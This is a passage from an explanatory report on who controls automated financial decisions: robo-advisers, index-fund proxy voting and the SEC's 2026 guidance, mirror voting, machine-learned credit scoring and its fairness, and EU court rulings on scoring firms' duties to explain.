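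Wealthfront enrolled clients automatically but said they could use the feature at their discretion. InvestmentNews reported in *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* that the fund held more than $860 million about a year after the launch. That total is poor evidence that clients wanted the fund, because research on 401(k) plans had established years earlier that most people stay where a default puts them.

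### Whether human advisers are any better

Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. In an experiment published in 2012, Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent actors posing as clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. Many advisers recommended expensive active funds, even to actors whose supposed portfolio consisted of cheap index funds. Honest advisers can also cost their clients money. Loos and colleagues cite research suggesting that advisers pass on bad habits that they follow with their own money, such as buying whatever has recently gone up.

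Robo-advisers compare well with human advisers on cost. At the original fee, moving 20 per cent of a $100,000 account into Wealthfront's fund cost the client about $70 a year more than the average fund she already held. A human adviser who charges 1 per cent, a common rate, would take $1,000 a year. The fund's early losses, about $1,800 on that account, were much larger than its fee, but a human adviser could have recommended the same fund. Robo-advisers also don't have to favour their owners' funds. The German bank's program ranked funds by cost and gave no preference to those of its parent company.

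A program is more dangerous than a dishonest adviser because it reaches more people. The adviser can mislead only the clients he sees, whereas Schwab's policy on cash applied to everyone who used the service. But a single policy also leaves records that a regulator can examine, and the SEC was able to compare Schwab's internal analyses with its advertising. Clients had no access to those analyses, so they could see how much cash they held but not the reason for it.

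### Who was in control

For a worker in a default target-date fund and a client of an automatic robo-adviser in about 2018, the five questions have these answers.

1. Who sets the goal? The employer sets the worker's contribution and picks the fund, unless she steps in. The robo-adviser's client states her own goal and her attitude to risk.
2. Who can change the rule? The fund company can redraw the path, and the employer can switch funds. The robo-adviser can change the formula or add a new fund, as Wealthfront did.
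3. Who can override a single decision? Neither saver can usually stop a particular trade. The worker can move to another fund on the employer's list, and the client can change her risk score or turn off some features.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The worker can stop contributing at any time, but taking money out early usually means tax and a penalty. The client can leave on any business day, perhaps with a tax bill. Many people in both positions never reconsider.
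5. Who bears the loss? The worker and the client. The law largely protects an employer that uses an approved default, and a robo-adviser pays only if a regulator or a court finds that it broke the rules, or if it settles.

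## Who votes the shares held by index funds, 2008 to 2026

Savers who invest through an index fund give up the votes that come with the shares, whether they chose the fund themselves or were placed in it through a default retirement fund or robo-adviser. One saver's votes have very little effect, but the combined votes of millions have given three fund managers major influence at almost every large American company.

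### How a saver gives up her vote

A company's shareholders elect its directors, vote on executives' pay and on proposals from other shareholders, and decide on most mergers. Few attend the meetings where these votes are held. Most vote by proxy, which means they give instructions in advance and someone else casts the vote for them.

Suppose that the saver from the first section puts her $20,000 into a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

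1. She buys shares in the fund, and the fund buys shares in about 500 companies. The fund is now the companies' shareholder, and she is not.
2. The votes therefore belong to the fund. Its board decides how much voting authority to give the fund manager, and usually gives all of it.
3. The manager has a stewardship team, a small staff that deals with companies about votes. The team writes a voting policy that covers all the companies in the index.
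4. At each meeting the team votes the fund's shares according to that policy, including the small part that she paid for.

In *Opt-In Stewardship*, the law professor Sean Griffith points out that fund managers vote these shares although the gains and losses go to the funds' investors. Those investors have little reason to object. Someone with $20,000 in an index fund has a $200 stake in a company that makes up 1 per cent of the index, so reading a long document about its directors would not be worth the time.

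### Three managers and five hundred companies

From 2009 to 2018, American index funds took in more than $3.4 trillion, eighteen times as much as active funds, according to Bebchuk and Hirst's *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019). Most of it went to the Big Three: BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Bebchuk and Hirst attribute this mainly to costs. A $10 billion fund costs much less per dollar to run than a $100 million fund, so it can charge lower fees and attract still more money.

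The Big Three's average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2 per cent in 1998 to 20.5 per cent in 2017. Their share of the votes is higher because they vote nearly all their shares and many other holders don't vote. In 2018 they cast about 25 per cent of the votes in director elections. By then the political economists Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo had found that the Big Three together were the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies, a figure cited in *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026).

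Bebchuk and Hirst projected that, if past trends continued, the Big Three would cast about 34 per cent of the votes within a decade and 41 per cent within two. The latest estimate, from *Mirror Voting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), is that index funds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies. This estimate covers all index funds, whereas Bebchuk and Hirst counted everything the Big Three managed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest a rapid rise since 2018.

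Even John Bogle, who sold the first index fund to the public, warned that a handful of giant institutions might one day have voting control of virtually every large American company (quoted in the Mercatus Center's *Reforming Index Fund Voting*). John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, called a similar prospect "the problem of twelve" because he thought twelve management teams might gain practical power over most public companies.

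### Do the managers use their power?

Coates feared that fund managers would use their votes too much. They are able to act as a block. About a decade ago, BlackRock's funds voted differently from one another on only 18 of every 100,000 proposals, and Vanguard's on 6. In 2015 Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who buys stakes in companies to change how they are run, tried to win seats on the board of the chemical company DuPont. The Big Three voted for the company's candidates, and he lost.

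Bebchuk and Hirst think index fund managers have too little reason to oppose company executives. BlackRock's main S&P 500 fund charges 0.03 per cent a year. Suppose the fund holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and BlackRock's staff persuade the board to drop a bad takeover, which raises the value of the shares by 1 per cent. The fund's investors gain $10 million, but BlackRock's fee rises by $3,000 a year, which would not pay for a week of a good analyst's time. Investors in rival index funds gain just as much from the work, and their managers spend nothing on it.

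The managers' budgets fit this argument. According to figures from Bebchuk and Hirst, cited by Hu and colleagues, BlackRock spent fewer than four working days and $5,000 a year on stewardship for each $1 billion it had invested in a company. Vanguard and State Street spent about half as much. An active manager who dislikes how a company is run can sell the shares, but an index fund has to keep them.

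The Big Three index fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) used to follow management's recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time. That share is high for most investors because most votes are routine, so a comparison between investors is more useful. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* finds that, over the three years to June 2025, European fund managers dissented from management more often than any of the American groups, so American managers in general are fairly deferential.

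Voting records also leave out private influence. BlackRock held more than 1,500 private meetings with companies in the year to mid-2015, and a board that expects to lose BlackRock's vote may change its plans before shareholders vote. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. The two fears are compatible, because a manager can have enough votes to decide a close contest but too little at stake to study it.

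### Pressure from Washington

Politicians have tried to limit the managers' freedom to use these votes. In 2025 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into the Big Three's voting, and members of Congress reintroduced the INDEX Act, which would take most voting decisions away from the largest index fund managers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the rules on the firms that advise fund managers how to vote.

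All three managers now let some investors choose how their part of a fund votes. Vanguard also split its voting between two separate teams starting in 2026, according to its *2025 investment stewardship annual report*. The timing suggests that political pressure played a part, but the managers may have welcomed the changes. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the funds would often prefer not to vote at all.

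Shareholders also have less to vote on. Investors submitted 789 proposals to American companies in 2026, down from 951 in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Average support for such proposals was 27.9 per cent (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish its rule on when a company must include a shareholder's proposal on the ballot, which would leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules (SEC, 2026, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*). If the SEC does so, whoever votes an index fund's shares may have fewer ways to criticise a board other than voting against its directors.

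### The firms that advise the voters

Many fund managers in turn delegate part of the decision to a proxy adviser. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate this business. They research each company's ballot, recommend how to vote and provide software that sends in the votes.

Brian Daly, the SEC official in charge of investment management, traced the growth of proxy advisers to the government's own rules. His speech to New York lawyers, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), began with a 1988 Labor Department letter that treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to savers. The SEC adopted a similar principle in 2003. Managers gradually concluded that they had to vote on everything, although the SEC had never quite required it. In 2004, SEC staff also suggested that a manager with a conflict of interest could rely on an outside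 adviser's recommendation. Managers came to see relying on an adviser as legal protection, much as lenders had come to see scorecards.

Many managers now use the adviser's recommendation as their default vote. They can override it, but Daly remarked that overriding any default takes effort. Underwriters in the 1990s could also override a program that returned "accept", but they rarely investigated further.

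Daly serves in the Trump administration, which regards the advisers as politically biased, and he may exaggerate their power. Hu and colleagues cite research that found a group of funds whose votes matched ISS recommendations almost perfectly. But they also cite a finding that, when ISS and management disagree, many more investors consistently side with management than with ISS. In the DuPont contest, the Big Three voted against ISS's advice. The SEC's only penalty for mechanical voting was $150,000, paid by a firm called Toews that had supported every management proposal and opposed every shareholder proposal at more than 200 meetings.

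Proxy advisers probably have the most influence over managers who are too small to employ their own voting staff. According to UAO Fiduciary, Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing standard recommendations in 2027 and apply each client's own policy instead. Clients would then have to decide what they want. UAO Fiduciary notes the risk that managers with few staff will drift towards voting with management.

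### Using AI to decide votes

Daly ended his speech by recommending AI for proxy voting. In the full text, published as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026), he imagined an agent that reads hundreds of companies' voting documents, compares them with the manager's stated values and recommends votes, all at almost no cost. JPMorgan's asset management arm has reportedly built its own AI system for this work.

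Cheap research would weaken part of Bebchuk and Hirst's argument. If a program can study a takeover for a few dollars, an extra $3,000 in fees is enough to pay for it. But cheap research would not give the manager a reason to act on an unwelcome finding. A manager who hopes to run a company's retirement plan has the same motive to support its board whether a person or a program did the research.

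Daly said people would need to review the agent's output. But managers want an agent because their staff cannot read every ballot, so the staff will probably check only a sample. A manager could make that sample more useful by focusing on disputed votes and recording each time its staff overruled the agent. If many managers used the same model with similar instructions, the model's recommendations could become as influential as those of ISS.

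An agent could also work for the saver, reviewing the 500 companies she has no time to study and applying her own views. At present she could not use its advice, because index funds do not usually let her decide individual votes.

### What Vanguard offers its savers

Vanguard has gone furthest in returning votes to small investors. Since 2023 its Investor Choice programme has let investors in certain funds choose a policy for voting their share of the fund's holdings. Vanguard (2026) reported 507,000 participants with $151 billion, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. The programme covers about $4 trillion, so investors have chosen a policy for less than 4 per cent of the money.

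Some of the growth came from making more people eligible. In October 2025, Vanguard added S&P 500 funds worth $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg headline listed by Shareholder Forum.

The table gives each policy's share of the money whose owners made a choice.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
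| Egan-Jones policy focused on wealth | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis policy on environmental, social and governance issues | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror other shareholders | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Do not vote | 2% | 2% | withdrawn | withdrawn |

More than a quarter of this money stayed with the fund's own policy, and another 38 per cent went to company boards. That leaves about $53 billion, or 1.3 per cent of the eligible total, under neither the fund's policy nor the board's. Savers' choices have therefore had little effect on the outcome of votes so far, and much of that effect favours management. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that two shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 would have failed if all shares held by index funds had been voted as Vanguard's participants chose.

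Vanguard decides which voting policies to offer. In 2025 it added two and removed the option of not voting. The saver picks one policy for all companies, so she cannot support a board on a merger and oppose it on pay unless that policy does both.

Investors say they want more influence than they exercise. In a survey Vanguard commissioned in 2026, 85 per cent of investors said it was important for fund managers to consider their preferences, Almazora reports. Low participation may be due to inertia, as with 401(k) defaults, or may be a sensible response to a vote worth very little. Large institutions, which have staff to decide, take part more often. At BlackRock, institutions with about a quarter of the eligible money had joined its programme, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the small accounts it invited.

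Nearly 80 employers take part in Vanguard's programme on behalf of retirement plans with more than a million workers. In those plans the voting decision has moved from the fund manager to the employer, rather than to the workers themselves.

Savers' preferences differ, which is an argument for offering a choice even if few use it. Among Vanguard account holders who made a choice, 38 per cent of those under 30 picked the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 62 to 80. Vanguard plans to extend the programme in 2027 to all its funds that track American shares.

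### The SEC makes voting optional

In December 2026 the SEC told fund managers that they need not vote at all. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (Release IA-7041) applies in particular to "passive" clients, a term that covers index funds and some funds that pick shares by formula. A manager and its client can agree that the manager will not vote.

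- **No vote.** The manager leaves the shares out of the meeting altogether.
- **Abstention.** The manager sends in a ballot marked "abstain" on every question.
- **Limited voting.** The manager votes only on certain matters, such as mergers or contested elections.
- **Mirror voting.** The manager divides the fund's votes in the same proportions as those of other shareholders.
- **Pass-through voting.** Investors in the fund state their preferences or pick a policy, and the fund's votes reflect their choices.

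The manager has to explain the arrangement fully and get the client's informed consent. But an index fund manager's client is the fund itself, and the fund's board gives the consent. A saver could therefore learn from a disclosure document that her fund no longer votes.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that managers of index funds should consider whether paying for research and voting suits a low-cost fund (EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026)). Cutting this spending would save investors very little. BlackRock's stewardship costs $5,000 a year for each $1 billion of assets, or about ten cents for a saver with $20,000. Fees to proxy advisers would add to that, but the choice between these arrangements affects who controls companies much more than what savers pay.

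### Who gains when index funds step back

Suppose a company has 100 shares and index funds own 25 of them. Holders of 60 of the other 75 shares vote on a shareholder's proposal, with 33 shares in favour and 27 against. The index fund manager opposes it. In the last row, savers with 4 per cent of the index funds' shares choose to support the proposal, and the manager votes the rest.

| What the index funds do | For | Against | Support among votes cast |
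|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as the manager decides | 33 | 52 | 39% |
| Do not vote | 33 | 27 | 55% |
| Abstain | 33 | 27 | 55% |
| Mirror the other holders | 46.75 | 38.25 | 55% |
| Pass votes through | 34 | 51 | 40% |

If the manager stops deciding, the proposal passes in most cases, because the other shareholders determine the result. It fails if the manager abstains at a company that requires a majority of the shares present, because the 25 abstentions count as present and support is only 33 out of 85.

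Other large shareholders gain the most if index funds mirror the other votes or abstain. A founder with 40 of 100 shares can lose a vote today, but without the index funds' 25 shares he would hold 40 of the 75 that decide the outcome and win every ordinary vote. An activist's 6 per cent stake would carry the weight of 8 per cent. The law firm White & Case, cited by Hu and colleagues, warned that mirroring could also strengthen proxy advisers, because many of the remaining voters follow their advice.

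Pass-through voting barely changes the result in this example because so few savers use it, though it gives some influence to those who do and to whoever writes the menu. Under limited voting, the manager would keep its power over mergers and contested elections, where a large block matters most.

Index funds that stay away from a shareholder meeting can also stop it from taking place. Most companies need a quorum, a minimum share of votes present, often a majority. Hu and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that about one meeting in ten would fall short without index funds. The SEC cites a September version of their paper that puts the figure at about 3 per cent. Even at the lower figure, some companies could not elect directors or approve a merger until they found more voters. If index funds abstain instead, their shares count towards the quorum.

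Atkinson and Macey argue in *Mirroring the Market* (2026) that mirror voting, though seemingly neutral, turns other shareholders' silence into support. In their extreme example, index funds own 50 of a company's 100 shares, and only one of the other 50 shares is voted. That vote is yes, the index funds copy it, and the proposal passes with 51 votes.

Mergers are a more realistic case, because they usually need a majority of all shares, including those that do not vote. Suppose index funds own 25 of 100 shares. Of the other 75 shares, 36 vote for a merger, 14 vote against it and 25 do not vote. Fewer than half of the 75 are in favour, but 72 per cent of the votes cast are. If the index funds split their votes in the same proportion, they add 18 votes in favour and the merger passes with 54. Atkinson and Macey would have index funds match the proportion of shares not voted too, by abstaining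 with some of their shares or not voting them.

Hu and colleagues recounted almost 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025 as if index funds had mirrored other shareholders, and only 12 results changed. This offers limited reassurance, because they assumed that the funds had originally voted in the same proportions as everyone at the meeting, and under that assumption mirroring would change almost nothing.

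Their own example shows why the assumption matters. Index funds cast 2.7 million votes for a director and 0.3 million against, while other holders cast 2.8 million for and 4.2 million against. The director wins with 55 per cent. If the index funds instead mirror the other holders' split, the director gets 40 per cent and loses. In a later version that counts differently, Hu and colleagues say only that mirroring would have changed fewer than half a per cent of results. In a sample of the original size, that could mean up to about 3,200 results, probably among the most disputed.

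Any such recount also assumes that shareholders would vote as they did before. Lund and Talley (2026) argue in *House of Mirrors* that mirroring can change how people behave. An activist who knows that index funds will copy how other shareholders vote has more reason to buy shares or campaign for votes.

Companies have a similar incentive, and some can now act on it by collecting standing instructions from individual shareholders to vote with the board. SEC staff cleared such programmes at Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla in 2025 and 2026 (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Companies do not have to offer any other standing instruction. Individuals vote only about 30 per cent of their shares, so the programmes could add many votes for the board.

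Goldman's 2025 vote on executive bonuses illustrates the effect. About a third of the votes cast were against the bonuses, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. If half of those shares had been voted with the board, opposition would have fallen from 33 to 29 per cent. Index funds that mirrored other shareholders' votes would have shifted in the same proportion, giving the board still more votes.

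The INDEX Act would require the largest fund managers to vote shares as their investors instruct, and to vote shares without instructions in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. Most savers would presumably give no instructions, so control of most of these votes would pass from fund managers to the other shareholders. The SEC's guidance leaves each fund to decide how to handle its votes.

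### Who was in control

The five questions have the following answers for the votes of a saver in a Vanguard S&P 500 fund in December 2026.

1. Who sets the goal? Vanguard, whose voting policy applies unless she picks another from its menu.
2. Who can change the rule? The fund's board and Vanguard can change the policy, the menu or the decision to vote at all. Congress could require mirroring.
3. Who can override a single decision? Vanguard's staff can when they apply the fund's own policy. The saver can switch policies but cannot decide a particular vote.
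4. Who can leave, and at what cost? Selling the fund is easy, but the manager of another index fund will usually vote her shares too. She could buy the companies' shares directly, which takes more work. The fund itself cannot sell a company whose board it dislikes.
5. Who bears the loss? The saver and the company's other shareholders, if a bad vote lowers the value of the shares. Vanguard loses a few hundredths of one per cent of that amount in fees.

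## Machine-learned credit decisions and the law on who decides, 2009 to 2026

A lender that buys credit scores keeps the right to decide, though the scoring firm may in effect settle most of the decisions, as a proxy adviser may for a fund manager that follows its voting advice. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled on whether a firm that calculates a score is itself making the decision when a low score leads a lender to refuse a loan. By then many lenders and scoring firms had replaced their scorecards with machine-learned models. Nobody can read such a model the way a clerk could read a scorecard, so it mattered more who had to explain a refusal.

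### A model without a table of points

A machine-learned credit model may use hundreds of facts about an applicant, whereas a scorecard from the 1970s used perhaps a dozen and gave each answer a fixed number of points. Analysts choose the data and the method, and software uses records of past loans to find the formula that best predicts which ones defaulted. In one common method, the random forest, the software builds hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and averages their predictions.

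Much of the gain comes from interactions, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Suppose that past loans defaulted at these rates.

| | Few recent credit applications | Many recent credit applications |
|---|---|---|
| Low card balances | 2% | 3% |
| High card balances | 4% | 15% |

Many recent applications should lower the score of someone with low balances by 12 points and that of someone with high balances by 42, on the scale where 20 points double the odds of a good loan. A simple scorecard has only one number for "many recent applications", so it is too harsh on the first person, too lenient on the second, or both. An analyst who noticed the pattern could add a line for the combination, but a random forest can pick up thousands of combinations that no analyst has thought of.

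The drawback is that there is no table of points to read. An analyst can still change one fact about an applicant and see how the score changes, but the result applies only to that applicant because it depends on all her other answers.

### Who gains from a better prediction

A more accurate model gives different risk estimates to borrowers whom the old model rated the same. If the old model gave each of 100 borrowers a 5 per cent chance of default, a better one might put 75 of them at 3 per cent and 25 at 11 per cent. The lender can then offer the 75 a lower rate, but the other 25 will pay more or get no loan.

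In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) examined how such gains would be distributed across racial groups. They predicted defaults on American mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning models. When they simulated a market in which lenders set interest rates using these predictions, rates differed more under machine learning than under the traditional models, both between and within groups.

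They considered two explanations. A flexible model might infer a borrower's race from facts that lenders may use, which they call triangulation. Or it might describe the link between those facts and default more closely, as in the table of card balances. The second explained most of the change. A ban on using race does little to prevent the gap, because the model mostly isn't inferring race. Regulators who could control a scorecard by removing forbidden lines have less control over a model like this.

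*Credit Scores* (2024), by contrast, found that a machine-learned score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably. The studies' different comparisons help reconcile their results. Fuster and colleagues changed the statistical method used to predict mortgage defaults, while *Credit Scores* compared a new model with conventional scores, which it found especially unreliable for people near the bottom. Whether a disadvantaged borrower gains depends a good deal on what the lender used before.

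Better methods also can't make up for missing records. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of the mortgage market, found that the errors in one widely used credit score came mainly from the data in credit files. Someone who has had one credit card for a year has a thin file, which gives even a sophisticated formula little information to use.

Automated lending is expected to be fairer partly because it removes the loan officer from the conversation. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, using the schedule that sets what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for the credit risk of the loans they guarantee. A lender has no credit-risk reason to charge one borrower more than another in the same part of the schedule. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more, both on these loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration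 (FHA), a government agency. The researchers estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year.

Online "fintech" lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had pricing gaps about as large as other lenders' on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On FHA loans their gaps were smaller from 2009 to 2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018 and 2019. So a lender that never meets a minority borrower can still charge her more, perhaps because its software predicts that she is less likely to shop around. The evidence on approvals was more favourable to fintech lenders. Bartlett and colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that lenders rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015, but found no such discrimination at fintech lenders.

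### A machine against the underwriters

These studies compare models or lenders after the fact. From 2013, a large American car-loan company instead assigned each application at random to either a human underwriter or a program that made the whole decision, including the price. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the program's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a default rate 6.8 per cent lower.

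About 2 million applications were randomly assigned to either underwriters or the program, and 140,000 became loans, according to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 per cent. The program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. Their interest rate was also 0.44 percentage points higher, which adds about $66 in the first year on a $15,000 loan. Some of the lender's extra profit therefore came from charging borrowers more.

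On simple, low-risk loans, the people did about as well as the program. They did worse than the program on risky and complicated loans, where defenders of human judgement would have expected them to be most useful.

Part of the reason is that the underwriters' goals differed from their employer's. The company had to outbid other lenders for each loan, and a low interest rate helped it win. For high-risk borrowers, it restricted loans above 125 per cent of the car's value. Human underwriters favoured loans just under that threshold, and made them to riskier people at lower rates. Among these loans, the program's were 8 percentage points less likely than the underwriters' to default within three years. Here automation gave control back to head office, much as scorecards had done in the branches of finance companies.

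### Giving lenders a slider

The car-loan program made the whole decision, whereas *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when people may adjust a model's recommendation. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network, another kind of machine-learned model, to score each customer and recommend a credit limit.

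Some companies required their credit staff to follow Credit2B's recommended limit strictly, some allowed a little leeway, and some required a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Most used the Credit2B report to document the loan. In November 2018 Credit2B gave a random half of the companies an on-screen slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended limit if they had private information about the customer. The report then showed the new limit, so it still served as documentation. By changing its software, the vendor had given its clients' staff more discretion.

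Staff with the slider moved further from the model than the others but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 per cent more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

The improvement came mainly from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For public companies, and for private firms that used social media, the extra discretion made no measurable difference. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. However, their total orders grew faster, and Costello and colleagues suggest that staff were accepting some credit risk to win business, an aim the model did not include.

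The experiment is less conclusive about losses than the 13 per cent figure suggests. Its main measure of default was whether a bill went from current to up to 30 days late, and two months is a short time to judge a lender. The control group also departed from the model quite often, so the experiment compared two levels of discretion.

The two experiments' apparent disagreement about difficult cases may reflect the different information people had. A supplier talks to its customers and learns of their orders before they appear in any database. An underwriter at a car-loan company mostly has the dealer's form, which the program can read too. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits both experiments. At a fintech company that lends to small businesses, loan officers added more profit beyond the model's advice when they used soft information,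 and less when their own interests interfered.

Loan officers' instructions also affect whether they use what they know. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which some loan officers were urged to question an AI system's recommendations. They made more accurate and fairer decisions than when they accepted the advice automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). To get this benefit, a lender has to give its officers time to disagree, which reduces the savings that led it to automate.

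### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

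Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them significantly. The exceptions are when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Anyone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

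*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a gap that a Wiesbaden court saw in this protection. If only the lender counts as making the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA owes the applicant no explanation. The lender can't give one either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly serious effects, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. Software clearly produced the score, and refusing credit is clearly serious, so the difficulty was whether a score that SCHUFA sends to somebody else can be a decision. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that a poor score led lenders to refuse credit "in almost all cases", as the law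 firm TLT quotes the judgment. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA's argument relied on formal control, since the lender had the right to approve OQ whatever her score. The CJEU looked at effective control instead. Because lenders almost never used that right, the court attached the legal duties to SCHUFA, whose score determined the decision in practice.

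According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, the court also interpreted Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided it (Michalsons, another law firm, reproduces the order).

The ruling's weak point is the phrase "draws strongly". The CJEU set no threshold for it and had no figures on how often lenders approve people with poor scores. A scoring firm can try to escape the ruling by persuading its clients to have an employee look at each refusal. The applicant benefits if the employee really reconsiders the case. But an overloaded underwriter might just click "confirm", in which case the score still determines the outcome and the applicant has to prove that it did.

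### What the applicant may learn

A second case established what a scoring firm has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

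According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a court-appointed expert then proposed that CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check these, the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For a 1970s scorecard, this disclosure would have been a page of points and a list of results, but the formula alone for a random forest could run to thousands of pages.

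The CJEU instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, according to a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy site. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard, but telling CK how far different data would have changed her result might. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against CK's. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

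This suits machine-learned models better than the expert's list does. In the table of card balances, an applicant with low balances could learn that fewer recent applications would have gained her 12 points, while one with high balances could learn that they would have gained her 42. Both answers are true and short, but neither applicant can tell from hers whether the model treats people like her fairly, because judging that requires comparing many scores. A regulator with access to the model could find out.

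The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The firm that builds one will have to manage its risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and design it so that a person can disregard its output or stop it. A bank that uses one will have to assign trained staff to oversee it, assess its effect on people's rights and tell applicants that it is being used. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed that summer, postponed them to December 2027. Until then, applicants depend mainly on their rights under the GDPR, which they have to invoke themselves.

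### The fight over the American mortgage score

While European courts considered what duties scoring firms had to applicants, the main dispute in the United States was over how much the firms could charge lenders. Fair, Isaac, which renamed itself FICO in 2009, still supplied the only credit score that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted, and by 2025 the accepted versions were about twenty years old.

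FICO's royalty for a mortgage score had long been under a dollar, but it was $3.50 in 2024 and $4.95 in 2025. A lender normally buys a score from each of the three credit bureaus for each borrower, so the royalties on a couple's six scores came to $21 in 2024 and $29.70 in 2025. These sums are small beside the other costs of a mortgage, but lenders also pay them for applicants who never complete a loan. Lenders had no other score to use, so FICO was in the position of the mine owner in Hart's example, whose only customer had built its power plant next door.

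FICO was also in dispute with the credit bureaus because they resold its scores at a markup. In October 2025 it offered to license scores directly to the firms that compile credit reports for mortgage lenders, for either $10 a score or $4.95 plus a fee when a loan closed. FICO said lenders were already paying about $10 after the bureaus' markup. The change gave lenders another way to buy the same scores and shifted power from the bureaus to FICO.

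The three credit bureaus had already created a rival score, VantageScore, in 2006, and its 4.0 version used machine learning to help score people with little credit history. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008, approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO score in 2022 and planned to make lenders supply both. In July 2025 the agency's director, William Pulte, announced that lenders could choose VantageScore 4.0 instead of FICO, though they still had to wait for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to adapt their systems.

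Competition should restrain FICO's prices, but it does less to make lenders independent. They may choose only between scores that the regulator has approved, and the credit bureaus, whose files lenders have to buy anyway, own VantageScore.

Letting the lender choose between scores for each borrower would also inflate the scores it reports. Suppose a borrower's true score is 640, and that FICO and VantageScore are each equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, independently of each other. A lender that submits the higher score will report 660 three times out of four, and 650 on average. Neither score has become less accurate, but the loan's buyer gets a score that is 10 points too high on average, and bears any extra losses. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can prevent this by making each lender stick to one score.

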